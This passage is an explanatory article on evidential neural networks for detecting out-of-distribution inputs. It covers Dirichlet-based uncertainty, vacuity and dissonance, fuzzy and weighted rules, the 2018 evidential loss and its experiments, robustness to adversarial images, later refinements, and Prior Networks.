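# Evidential neural networks for spotting unfamiliar inputs, and adding hand-written rules to them

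## Unfamiliar inputs, evidence and rules: the basic ideas

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as images, into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each class, while an evidential neural network is one that outputs an amount of evidence for each. If the evidence for every class is close to zero, the network has little basis for choosing one, and a person or another program can decide instead. Researchers have used these networks since 2018 to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Some have also combined them, or closely related networks, with hand-written rules, hoping that the rules can make up for missing training examples.

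### Why a digit classifier has no answer for a letter

Suppose engineers train a network on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The last layer produces ten scores, z₀ to z₉, one per digit, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + … + exp(z₉))

Every pₖ is positive and the ten always sum to one. If someone feeds the network a letter A, all of the probability still goes to digits, because the formula has no output for anything else. The best possible output would be 0.1 for each digit, but that is ambiguous, since a digit too smudged to read should produce the same ten numbers.

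In practice the output is rarely that flat. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so it discards anything their overall size might have revealed about the strength of the match. A score of 3 for "4" and 0 for every other digit gives "4" a probability of 69%, and so do scores of 103 and 100. Softmax is also exponential, so widening the gap from 3 to 5 raises the probability from 69% to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured the result in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their digit classifier gave its top-ranked digit an average probability of 92% on notMNIST, a collection of typeface letters, and 91% on random noise, compared with 86% on real digits that it got wrong.

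Ordinary training does not prepare a network for unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Training rewarded only the features that separate cats from dogs, so if the aeroplane happens to have some of those features, the classifier can label it a dog with high confidence.

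### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, as the letter does for the digit classifier. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that an input can be OOD even when its class is in the training data. If a training set of cats and dogs has no photos of a particular dog breed, that breed is OOD, although "dog" is still the right label. Li and colleagues call this covariate shift, because the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes. They use the term semantic shift for new classes, where no available label is correct.

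*Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes near OOD inputs as unseen classes similar to those in the training data, and far OOD inputs as substantially different in content or domain. For MNIST, Valdenegro-Toro lists notMNIST (letters) as near and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) as far. The labels are less clear-cut for larger collections. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the usual near and far groups for ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, depend on how hard the inputs are to detect and little on their meaning. It is therefore partly true by construction that detectors do worse on "near" inputs. The same paper puts the nature photographs of iNaturalist in the far group, while Valdenegro-Toro puts them in the near group, so comparing two "far OOD" scores requires checking which datasets were used.

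Unfamiliar inputs also differ in whether the designers foresaw them. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), borrowing from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known knowns, defines known unknown classes as those that appear in training as labelled negative examples, and unknown unknown classes as those about which training provides no information. A slightly wider usage is more convenient for evidential networks. A known unknown is a kind of unfamiliar input that the designers foresaw and could train or test for, and an unknown unknown is a kind that nobody foresaw, so neither training nor testing covered it. Strictly, no experiment can contain an unknown unknown, because choosing a test set means foreseeing what is in it. Experimenters can only imitate one, by keeping the unfamiliar data out of training and every tuning decision.

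There are also two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. For example, past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a model trained on one cat and a hundred dogs makes fewer errors on cats once cat pictures are added to its training set. In a digit classifier, a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, and a letter should produce epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that many detection methods measure neither kind cleanly. Doubt about which known label fits an input is different from doubt about whether the input belongs to any known class. The scrawl's label is very uncertain even though the scrawl is in-distribution.

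Researchers mostly score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher "unfamiliarity" score than a random familiar one. Suppose three unfamiliar inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three familiar ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The unfamiliar input has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

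Because AUROC measures only ranking, it can be decent even when the probabilities are unreasonable. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment with the letters, the top softmax probability averaged 92% on letters but still reached an AUROC of 0.85, because digits tended to score higher. AUROC also depends heavily on how similar the unfamiliar inputs are to the training data. Valdenegro-Toro got 0.97 for clothing against digits, though a few garments still received very low uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, tested it on dogs, and got 0.537 from a detector that measures distance in the network's internal features.

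AUROC also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are, a weakness that Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged. A detector might catch 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, the detector will raise about 55 false alarms for every unfamiliar input it catches.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Evidential networks take their vocabulary from Dempster-Shafer theory, which gives ignorance a place of its own. A mass function m distributes a total of one over sets of classes, with nothing on the empty set. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, give the two quantities that follow from it for any set A:

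Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that lie inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

Belief is the support that points to A and nowhere else. Plausibility is everything that fails to contradict A. Say that a smudged digit leads to mass 0.5 on {4}, 0.3 on {4, 9} and 0.2 on the set of all ten digits. Then "4" has belief 0.5 and plausibility 1, "9" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.5, and "7" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. (Dempster's rule of combination merges mass functions from independent sources.)

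Total ignorance means putting all the mass on the full set, which leaves every digit with belief 0 and plausibility 1. Ten probabilities of 0.1 cannot express this. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) interprets mass on the full set as "I lack evidence", not as a claim that the classes are equally likely. This definition does not guarantee that a trained network's output will behave that way, and the same paper tested whether it does. On 10,000 test images, the mass on the full set rose with disagreement among human annotators, though weakly (a rank correlation of 0.28). On 1,514 sentence pairs the correlation was 0.35, slightly lower than the 0.39 for the entropy of a plain softmax, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. People often disagree because an item is ambiguous, so this is a loose test of ignorance.

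The full set contains only the ten digits, so mass on it means "this could be any digit". Concluding that the input is not a digit requires a further inference. Some variants of the theory, including the transferable belief model that Guo and colleagues describe, allow for an incomplete list of classes, but the standard evidential network assumes the list is complete.

### From evidence to a Dirichlet distribution

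Subjective logic, a formalism that Audun Jøsang developed, simplifies matters by allowing mass only on single classes and on the full set. With K classes that leaves K beliefs b₁ to b_K and one uncertainty u, which together sum to one. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, compute all of them from the evidence eₖ ≥ 0 that a network outputs for each class:

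αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = α₁ + … + α_K

bₖ = eₖ / S, u = K / S

The numbers αₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Its density at a list (p₁, …, p_K) is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(αₖ − 1). When every αₖ equals 1, the density is the same for every list. As evidence accumulates, the density concentrates around particular lists. The prediction is the average list, in which class k has probability αₖ / S.

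The "+ 1" comes from treating the parameters as counts. Cerutti, Kaplan and Şensoy, in *Evidential Reasoning and Learning*, call them pseudocounts. Someone who starts from the flat distribution, where every αₖ is 1, and then observes class k a number of times adds that number to αₖ. In a network, the evidence is the output of the last layer rather than a count. The formulas don't force that output to be small for an unfamiliar input, so training has to make it small, if it can.

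Sensoy and colleagues work through a case with ten classes. Before any evidence, all ten parameters are 1, so S = 10, u = 1 and each class has expected probability 0.1. If one class then receives 40 units of evidence, its parameter becomes 41 and S becomes 50. The belief in that class is 40/50 = 0.8 and the uncertainty is 10/50 = 0.2. The expected probability of the class is 41/50 = 0.82, slightly above the belief, because the uncertainty of 0.2 is split equally among the ten classes, adding 0.02 to each.

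The sharing rule is a choice, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version, u = W / (total evidence + W), where W is a positive prior weight. Setting W to the number of classes yields the formulas above. With this setting, the same 40 units of evidence would leave an uncertainty of 0.96 in a problem with a thousand classes, so raw values of u do not transfer between tasks. A later variant, R-EDL, makes W adjustable.

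### No evidence versus conflicting evidence

The quantity u = K / S is called vacuity because it measures missing evidence. A classifier can also be unsure because it has ample but conflicting evidence. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with two clusters of training examples and four test points. Two points, one inside each cluster, should get confident labels. The third lies where the clusters meet, near many examples of both classes, and should get a belief near one half for each class, with low vacuity. The fourth lies far from all the training examples and should get almost no belief in either class.

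Dissonance is the measure of conflict. It starts from the balance between two beliefs, which *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) defines as

Bal(bⱼ, bᵢ) = 1 − |bⱼ − bᵢ| / (bⱼ + bᵢ)

Balance is 1 for equal beliefs and 0 if one of them is zero. For each class, one averages its balance with the rival classes, giving more weight to rivals with more belief, and multiplies the average by the class's own belief. The sum over classes is the dissonance:

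Diss = Σᵢ bᵢ × [ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ Bal(bⱼ, bᵢ) ] / [ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ ]

Where no rival has any belief, the term counts as zero. The table applies this to the ten-digit problem.

| Evidence | S | Highest expected probability | Vacuity | Dissonance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40 for "4" | 50 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 30 for "4", 10 for "9" | 50 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 20 for "4", 20 for "9" | 50 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
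| 495 for "4", 495 for "9" | 1,000 | 0.496 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The differences in dissonance across those three rows come only from how the 40 units are divided, which has no effect on vacuity. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) gives a two-class example, comparing the Dirichlet parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1). Both give each class an expected probability of one half, so a method that uses only expected probabilities can't distinguish them. But the standard deviation of each class's probability is about 0.05 for (50, 50) and 0.29 for (1, 1), and vacuity is 0.02 and 1, respectively. The paper concludes that vacuity can separate OOD inputs from inputs near a class boundary, but this holds only if the network outputs little evidence for OOD inputs.

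*Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (2019) notes that dissonance can be high even when vacuity is high. By its formula, however, dissonance never exceeds the total belief, 1 − u. Vacuity is usually treated as epistemic uncertainty, but researchers disagree on how to classify the conflict that dissonance measures. Guo and colleagues also treat it as epistemic, while Gao and colleagues see both epistemic and aleatoric elements in it.

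### Rules, hard and weighted, and degrees of truth

A symbolic rule is a logical statement about named concepts, such as "a stop sign has eight sides". People can write rules without any training examples, which makes them attractive where data is sparse. Applying a rule to an image requires a concept detector, a network that recognises properties such as shape or colour from the pixels. The detector is itself a classifier, and if it ends in a softmax, it can confidently label an unfamiliar object "eight sides", just as a digit classifier can confidently label a letter "4".

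A hard rule allows no exceptions. Cerutti and colleagues use the textbook example of an alarm that sounds if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake. When the alarm sounds, the combination "no burglary and no earthquake" has probability zero, whatever any sensor reports. A weighted rule makes violations less likely but still possible. In a Markov logic network, one of the systems that Kaplan and colleagues considered extending to handle uncertainty, a situation that breaks a rule of weight w once is e^w times less probable than an otherwise equally likely situation that keeps it. For a weight of 2, that factor is about 7, and as the weight grows without limit, the rule becomes hard. Suppose a rule says that stop signs have eight sides, but snow covers one corner of a stop sign and the detector counts seven. If the rule is hard, it eliminates the right answer, whereas a weighted rule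 only makes that answer less probable.

Fuzzy logic instead allows concepts to be partly true. A membership function assigns each measurement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for each vague term. In Gao and colleagues' example, a temperature can be 0.3 "low" and 0.7 "medium" at once. The 0.7 describes how well the vague word "medium" fits a temperature that may be known exactly, whereas a probability of 0.7 describes uncertainty about something that is either true or false. Programs that feed softmax outputs into fuzzy rules therefore treat uncertainty as if it were vagueness. This often works, but the result doesn't separately show how much evidence supported it.

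Fuzzy logic evaluates "red and eight-sided" with a t-norm, a version of "and" for degrees of truth. A t-norm must not depend on the order or grouping of its arguments, must never fall when an argument rises, and must leave any value unchanged when combining it with 1. If "red" is 0.7 true and "eight-sided" is 0.9 true, the minimum gives 0.7, the product gives 0.63, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(0, a + b − 1), gives 0.6. A rule "if A then B" also has a degree of truth, which Łukasiewicz's definition sets to min(1, 1 − a + b), where a and b are the degrees of A and B. If "stop sign" is 0.9 true and "eight-sided" is only 0.4 true, the rule "if stop sign then eight-sided" is 0.5 true. Because this degree varies smoothly almost everywhere with a network's outputs, the network can learn by gradient descent to break the rule less.

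### Where the idea came from

The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored both 2018 papers under a single agreement, as part of a joint research programme called DAIS (Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences). According to DAIS's *Evidential Learning and Reasoning (ELR)*, the programme's evidential work had one strand on deep learning and one on logic programming. Military coalitions have little data for adapting an AI system, according to DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, because partners restrict what they share and conditions change. Kaplan and colleagues argued that such a system should weigh how similar the present case is to its training data and how much relevant data there was, then tell the human decision-maker how uncertain it is and why. They illustrated this with a peacekeeping commander who must choose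 a supply route through a city, using 100 days of observations and a market camera whose network separates normal from violent activity. One day the camera network outputs no evidence for either class, and the uncertainty about the route past the market rises to 0.13, compared with 0.02 when the camera shows normal activity. The commander's team looks at the footage and finds a crowd dancing in unison, which local experts identify as a ritual before an attack on a common enemy, so the commander orders a heavy escort. Kaplan and colleagues invented the scenario, including the camera network's output, so they assumed that the network would find no evidence for either class in footage of the dance.

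## The 2018 evidential classifier

How much evidence a real camera network outputs for an unfamiliar dance depends on how its designers train it. Most later work starts from the training method of Sensoy and colleagues, which uses one ordinary network and no symbolic rules. The network processes each image once, whereas an ensemble, a common alternative for measuring uncertainty, runs several networks on every image.

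### Three candidate losses

Sensoy and colleagues changed little in the network itself. They replaced the softmax at the end of a classifier with ReLU, which keeps positive scores and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs are the evidence, and adding one to each gives the Dirichlet parameters.

The harder choice was the loss, the number that training reduces. Training images come with class labels, but no label states how much evidence an image deserves. The loss therefore has to compare a whole Dirichlet distribution with a single correct answer. Sensoy and colleagues considered three ways of doing so. If c is the correct class, they are:

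Log loss: log S − log α_c

Expected cross-entropy: ψ(S) − ψ(α_c)

Expected squared error: Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1)

Here p̂ₖ = αₖ / S is the expected probability of class k, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. The log loss is the usual cross-entropy applied to the expected probabilities. The other two losses average a penalty over every list of probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution could produce.

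They chose squared error because it worked best in their trials. The two logarithmic losses produced excessively high beliefs and were less stable. They left the explanation to future work, but the algebra suggests part of it. When all the evidence favours the correct class, the logarithmic losses shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S and the squared error in proportion to 1/S², so adding more evidence soon does little to reduce the squared error.

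The first sum in the squared-error loss is the error, which falls as the average list of probabilities approaches the correct answer. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues proved that the error is always larger than the variance, which they took to mean that training favors fitting the labels over reducing the variance. They also proved that extra evidence for the correct class always reduces the error.

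A classifier with three classes, "4", "9" and "7", might output 5, 2 and 0 units of evidence for an image of a 4. The parameters are then 6, 3 and 1, so S = 10 and the expected probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Error = (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26

Variance = (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 11 = 0.049

The loss so far is 0.309. For the same outputs, the log loss would be 0.51 and the expected cross-entropy 0.55.

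### The penalty on wrong evidence

A network can fit its labels well and still output evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a large circle, which is good evidence for a zero but also appears in some sixes. If the training set has few such sixes, reducing the evidence that a circle produces may raise the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes. They wanted the total evidence to fall to zero for any image the network could not classify correctly, so they added a second term to the loss.

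This term sets the correct class's parameter to 1, so evidence for that class has no effect on the term, and keeps the others unchanged. It then measures how far the resulting Dirichlet distribution is from the flat one using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. In the example, the parameters become 1, 3 and 1, and the divergence is log 6 − 2 × (1/3 + 1/4) = 0.625.

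The weight of the penalty is min(1, t/10), where t counts epochs, or complete passes through the training data. It grows by 0.1 per epoch and stays at 1 from the tenth epoch onwards. The table shows the loss for the image of the 4 at the start and end of this schedule.

| Evidence for "4", "9", "7" | Error + variance | KL penalty | Loss in epoch 1 | Loss from epoch 10 | Vacuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
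| 5, 2, 0 | 0.309 | 0.625 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 50, 2, 0 | 0.011 | 0.625 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

With the penalty at full weight, the output 5, 2, 0 has a higher loss than an output with no evidence, even though it classifies the image correctly. In the first epoch, it has the lower loss. Sensoy and colleagues introduced the penalty gradually because they feared that a strong early penalty would push misclassified images to the flat distribution before the network could learn them.

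### Nothing in the loss concerns unfamiliar inputs

This loss is computed only from labelled training images, so training never directly makes the evidence small for other inputs, such as letters or clothing. Designers hope for high vacuity on those inputs, but the loss doesn't enforce it. Evidence can be high even far from all the training data. The Posterior Network, a later design, addresses this weakness by estimating how densely the training examples lie around an input.

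The KL penalty indirectly reduces the evidence for unfamiliar inputs. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, trained the 2018 method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes, and measured the evidence on images from other collections. It averaged 29 units with the penalty and 471 without it, compared with about 285 and 1,172 on familiar test images. However, 29 units over ten classes still correspond to a vacuity of only 0.26.

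Vacuity also has a problem on familiar images. According to *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), once the network fits its training data perfectly, an arbitrary setting determines the vacuity on those data. This adds to a separate dispute over whether vacuity has any statistical meaning.

### The experiments of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet, a small, older image network, on the MNIST digits. The evidential version classified 99.3% of test digits correctly, against 99.4% for the same network with softmax. The 99.3% figure is slightly too low because they counted every prediction with a vacuity of exactly 1 as an error, though such an output amounts to giving no answer. When the network rejected predictions above a vacuity threshold, accuracy on the rest rose as the threshold fell, eventually reaching 100%.

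They then showed the network the letters of notMNIST, for which the ideal output was maximum uncertainty. In their plots of uncertainty across the letters, the evidential network came much closer to the maximum than softmax, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks (which treat the weights as uncertain).

That comparison used the entropy of the expected probabilities, which was fair because the rival methods have no vacuity. But high entropy doesn't show that the evidence disappeared, since ample evidence spread evenly over the digits also gives maximum entropy. If the KL penalty also suppresses stray evidence on letters, so that what remains belongs mostly to one digit, entropy and vacuity will rise and fall together. The published curves can't show whether the penalty had this effect. They also cover only the unfamiliar images, so they give no AUROC for letters against digits.

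The second test trained a larger LeNet on five CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) and used the other five (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) as unfamiliar inputs. The evidential network was 83% accurate on the known classes, compared with 76% for softmax and 84% for the two best rivals. It again had the highest entropy on the unfamiliar classes. This test is harder than the one with digits and letters because the unfamiliar photos come from the same collection as the known ones, and a cat resembles a dog.

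For the method's best-known figure, Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in steps through 180 degrees. The softmax network labelled it a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between about 110 and 130, with high probability in both ranges. The evidential network's class probabilities dropped sharply after about 50 degrees, and its uncertainty rose. The correct label was still one of the available classes at every angle, so the rotated digit is a case of covariate shift.

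### Images altered to cause mistakes

Sensoy and colleagues also claimed that their network was robust to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a classifier fail. They made these with the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in one step. A network with dropout (randomly disabled units) was the most accurate on the altered digits, but it was confident in its mistakes. The evidential network was less accurate but had high entropy when it was wrong, which is safer if a person reviews uncertain cases.

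Stronger attacks gave a different result. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested several networks that output Dirichlet parameters, including the 2018 method. Under attack, the uncertainty estimates were unreliable for all three of their main uses: telling correct predictions from wrong ones, detecting altered images, and separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The 2020 preprint by Kopetzki and colleagues reports detailed results as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Like AUROC, AUPR measures ranking, but the score for random guessing depends on how common each kind of input is.

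On CIFAR-10, the 2018 method's AUPR for detecting altered images was between 42% and 49% at every attack strength. Random guessing would give 50% with equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, so the method's uncertainty did not help detect the altered ones. These attacks were designed only to change the predicted label. In one example, the method labeled altered versions of a frog photo "deer" and "bird", with about as much total evidence as for the original, or more.

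Kopetzki and colleagues then attacked the uncertainty estimates. On unaltered images, the 2018 method separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with an AUPR of 80%. Moderate changes to the house numbers reduced this to 35%, and changes of the same size to the familiar CIFAR-10 images reduced it to 22%. An attacker could therefore make unfamiliar inputs look familiar, or the reverse.

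The two sets of findings are compatible. The 2018 attack was weak, and Kopetzki and colleagues also found that some Dirichlet networks detected one-step attacks better than repeated ones. Even against one-step attacks, the result depends on the KL penalty. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, attacked networks they had trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low as the attack grew stronger and accuracy fell. A larger penalty raised vacuity on the altered images but lowered accuracy.

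Defences have had mixed success. In the 2021 study, adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, had only a minor effect on the robustness of the uncertainty estimates. Median smoothing, which takes the median output over many noisy copies of an input, helped significantly. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that several leading forms of adversarial training make classifiers more accurate under attack but make their uncertainty less useful for picking out mistakes.

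Sournac and colleagues' method trains an evidential network on pairs of original and altered images, and penalises differences between the logarithms of the two sets of Dirichlet parameters. This limits changes in both the prediction and the amount of evidence. For example, if no parameter's logarithm changes by more than 0.1, their sum S changes by at most 11% and each expected probability by at most 22%. On CIFAR-10, the method achieved a better balance of accuracy and uncertainty than earlier adversarial training. Sournac and colleagues score uncertainty by entropy, as in the 2018 comparison, and their benchmark covers clean, attacked and corrupted images.

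### Training images that teach nothing

The 2018 method works much less well on larger problems. Pandey and Yu (2023) reported in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* that, with ReLU and squared error, it reached 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 percentage points below softmax. They traced the gap to training images for which the network outputs no evidence for any class.

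Training adjusts a network by following the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each raw score zₖ. For an evidential network, the gradient is a product:

(change in loss per unit of evidence) × (change in evidence per unit of score)

ReLU outputs zero for every negative score, so a small change in a negative score doesn't change the evidence, and the second factor is zero. If all the scores for an image are negative, the product is zero for every class, and the image's label has no effect on the network. An output of "I do not know" is reasonable for an image that the network has yet to learn, but with ReLU it also prevents the network from learning from that image until training on other images makes at least one of its scores positive.

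Smoother functions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose the evidence is exp(zₖ), the loss is the log loss, and an image has 0.01 units of evidence for each of ten classes. The gradient for the correct class is about −0.009. A softmax network with ten equal scores would have a gradient of −0.9, a hundred times as strong. The KL penalty can't make up the difference, because it acts only on wrong classes and pushes their evidence towards zero.

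Pandey and colleagues demonstrated the failure by training LeNet on only four MNIST images, without dropout or the KL penalty. The softmax version soon learned all four. The evidential version learned two, while its evidence for the other two fell to nearly zero, and its accuracy was still 50% after 100 training steps.

Their fix adds a term to the loss that rewards evidence for the correct class. When that class's raw score z_c is negative, the term is −u × z_c, where u is the vacuity, which training treats as a constant. The term's gradient is −u, which is strongest, at −1, when there is no evidence. The gradient shrinks as evidence accumulates and is zero once the score is positive. The 2023 version used exponential evidence, and the 2025 paper extends the idea to other functions. The table gives test accuracies from the 2025 paper, all with the log loss that Sensoy and colleagues had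 not chosen.

| Dataset | ReLU | Exponential | Exponential with the new term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 98.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.5% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 33.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping ReLU, and the new term adds less than one percentage point. The term matters more when labels are scarce. With five training images for each of 100 classes, it raised the accuracy of a large pretrained network from 49% to 77%, and with one image per class, from 37% to 47%.

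The new term also limits the damage from a heavy KL penalty. At the full weight that the 2018 schedule reaches after ten epochs, the ordinary evidential network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.3%, with nearly flat predictions for many images. With the new term, accuracy was about 70%. The ordinary network had a lower calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, at 1.6% compared with 26.4% with the new term. A network with poor accuracy can still have a low calibration error if its confidence is also low.

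Pandey and colleagues also tested unfamiliar inputs, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. In the five-image setting with the KL penalty at full weight, the new term raised AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882. They scored unfamiliarity as one minus the highest class probability, so this result, like the 2018 comparison, doesn't test vacuity directly.

### Which of the original settings matter

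Chen and colleagues asked which parts of the method are essential to its success. They judged the fixed prior weight, the variance term and the KL penalty nonessential.

In the 2018 method, the prior weight W equals the number of classes. In a problem with 100 classes, 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the rest give that class an expected probability of only about 0.5. Chen and colleagues consider this counterintuitive. They replace the 1 in αₖ = eₖ + 1 with an adjustable number, which they chose using validation data: 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. With 0.1, the same evidence in the 100-class problem would give a probability of 0.91.

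They object to the variance term because it reaches zero only with infinite evidence, so it keeps encouraging overconfidence. A mathematical result also makes the term seem dispensable. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) proved that averaging a smooth loss over the Dirichlet distribution gives nearly the same value as applying the loss once to the average list of probabilities. The difference shrinks roughly as 1/(S + 1), and for squared error it is exactly the variance term.

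The objection to the KL penalty is that it pushes wrong-class evidence towards zero on every training image, when its inventors wanted to remove evidence only from images that the network gets wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that some evidence for "8" is appropriate when a badly written 3 looks like an 8. Dissonance also depends on such evidence. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) instead extends the penalty to all classes, including the correct one, to prevent large amounts of evidence from making the network overconfident.

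Chen and colleagues tested their changes in two stages. R-EDL makes the prior weight adjustable and drops the variance term, and Re-EDL also drops the KL penalty. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and used vacuity to detect images from six other collections, including house numbers, traffic signs and food. The average AUPR was 82.3% for the 2018 method, 83.7% for R-EDL and 85.5% for Re-EDL. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 84.5%, with about five times the computation.

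Dropping the penalty isn't always an improvement. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the test photos, R-EDL, which keeps the penalty, was more accurate than Re-EDL and better at detecting the noise. With few training examples, the two were about equal. Chen and colleagues think the penalty limits overfitting by keeping the outputs small, so "nonessential" here means only that the method can work without it.

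They do consider it essential to use αₖ / S in place of softmax. The constant added to the evidence matters because it preserves some information about the overall size of the scores. Hayta and colleagues show that without this constant, αₖ / S is exactly the softmax formula when the evidence is exp(zₖ). In their tests on short spoken commands, softmax and the other simplified versions were about as good as the 2018 method at withholding uncertain predictions, though that is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

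The CIFAR-10 results also show that vacuity added little in the original method. If all the evidence belongs to one class, the highest expected probability is 1 − u(K − 1)/K, so it ranks inputs in the same order as vacuity does. The KL penalty brings the network close to this case. When Chen and colleagues used the 2018 method to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers, both scores gave an AUPR of 82.3%. For Re-EDL, which leaves more evidence on the other classes, the highest probability gave 87.8% and vacuity gave 89.9%.

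## Training on substitute outliers: Prior Networks and EDL-GEN

The 2018 loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs, so the most direct remedy is to add such inputs to the training data and penalise evidence for them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, applied the idea to ordinary networks and named it outlier exposure. The training loss becomes

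loss on familiar examples + λ × loss on outliers

where λ is a weight that the designers choose. For a softmax classifier, the outlier loss is lowest when every class gets the same probability. A network with Dirichlet outputs allows a more specific target for outliers, which is no evidence for any class. Two methods use that target. Prior Networks rely on outliers that people select, and EDL-GEN generates its own. Neither involves symbolic rules.

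### A sharp target and a flat one

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed a network that outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, as the evidential network of the same year does. The main difference is in the training. The 2018 evidential loss sets no particular amount of evidence for an image, whereas a Prior Network has a target distribution for every training input. The target for a labelled image is a sharp Dirichlet distribution concentrated on the correct class, and the target for an outlier is the flat one. The loss is

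average of KL(sharp target ‖ output) over labelled images + average of KL(flat target ‖ output) over outliers

Malinin and Gales fixed the sum of the sharp target's parameters in advance, at 1,000 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. They gave the wrong classes a little probability, because a target with all its probability on one class is hard to learn. With ten classes, a sum of 100 and 1% probability for each wrong class, the target parameters are 91 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. That corresponds to 90 units of evidence and a vacuity of 0.1.

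A Prior Network computes its parameters as αₖ = exp(zₖ), without the added 1, so its expected probabilities equal the softmax probabilities. Ordinary training would therefore leave the sum of the parameters undetermined, but training toward the two targets constrains it.

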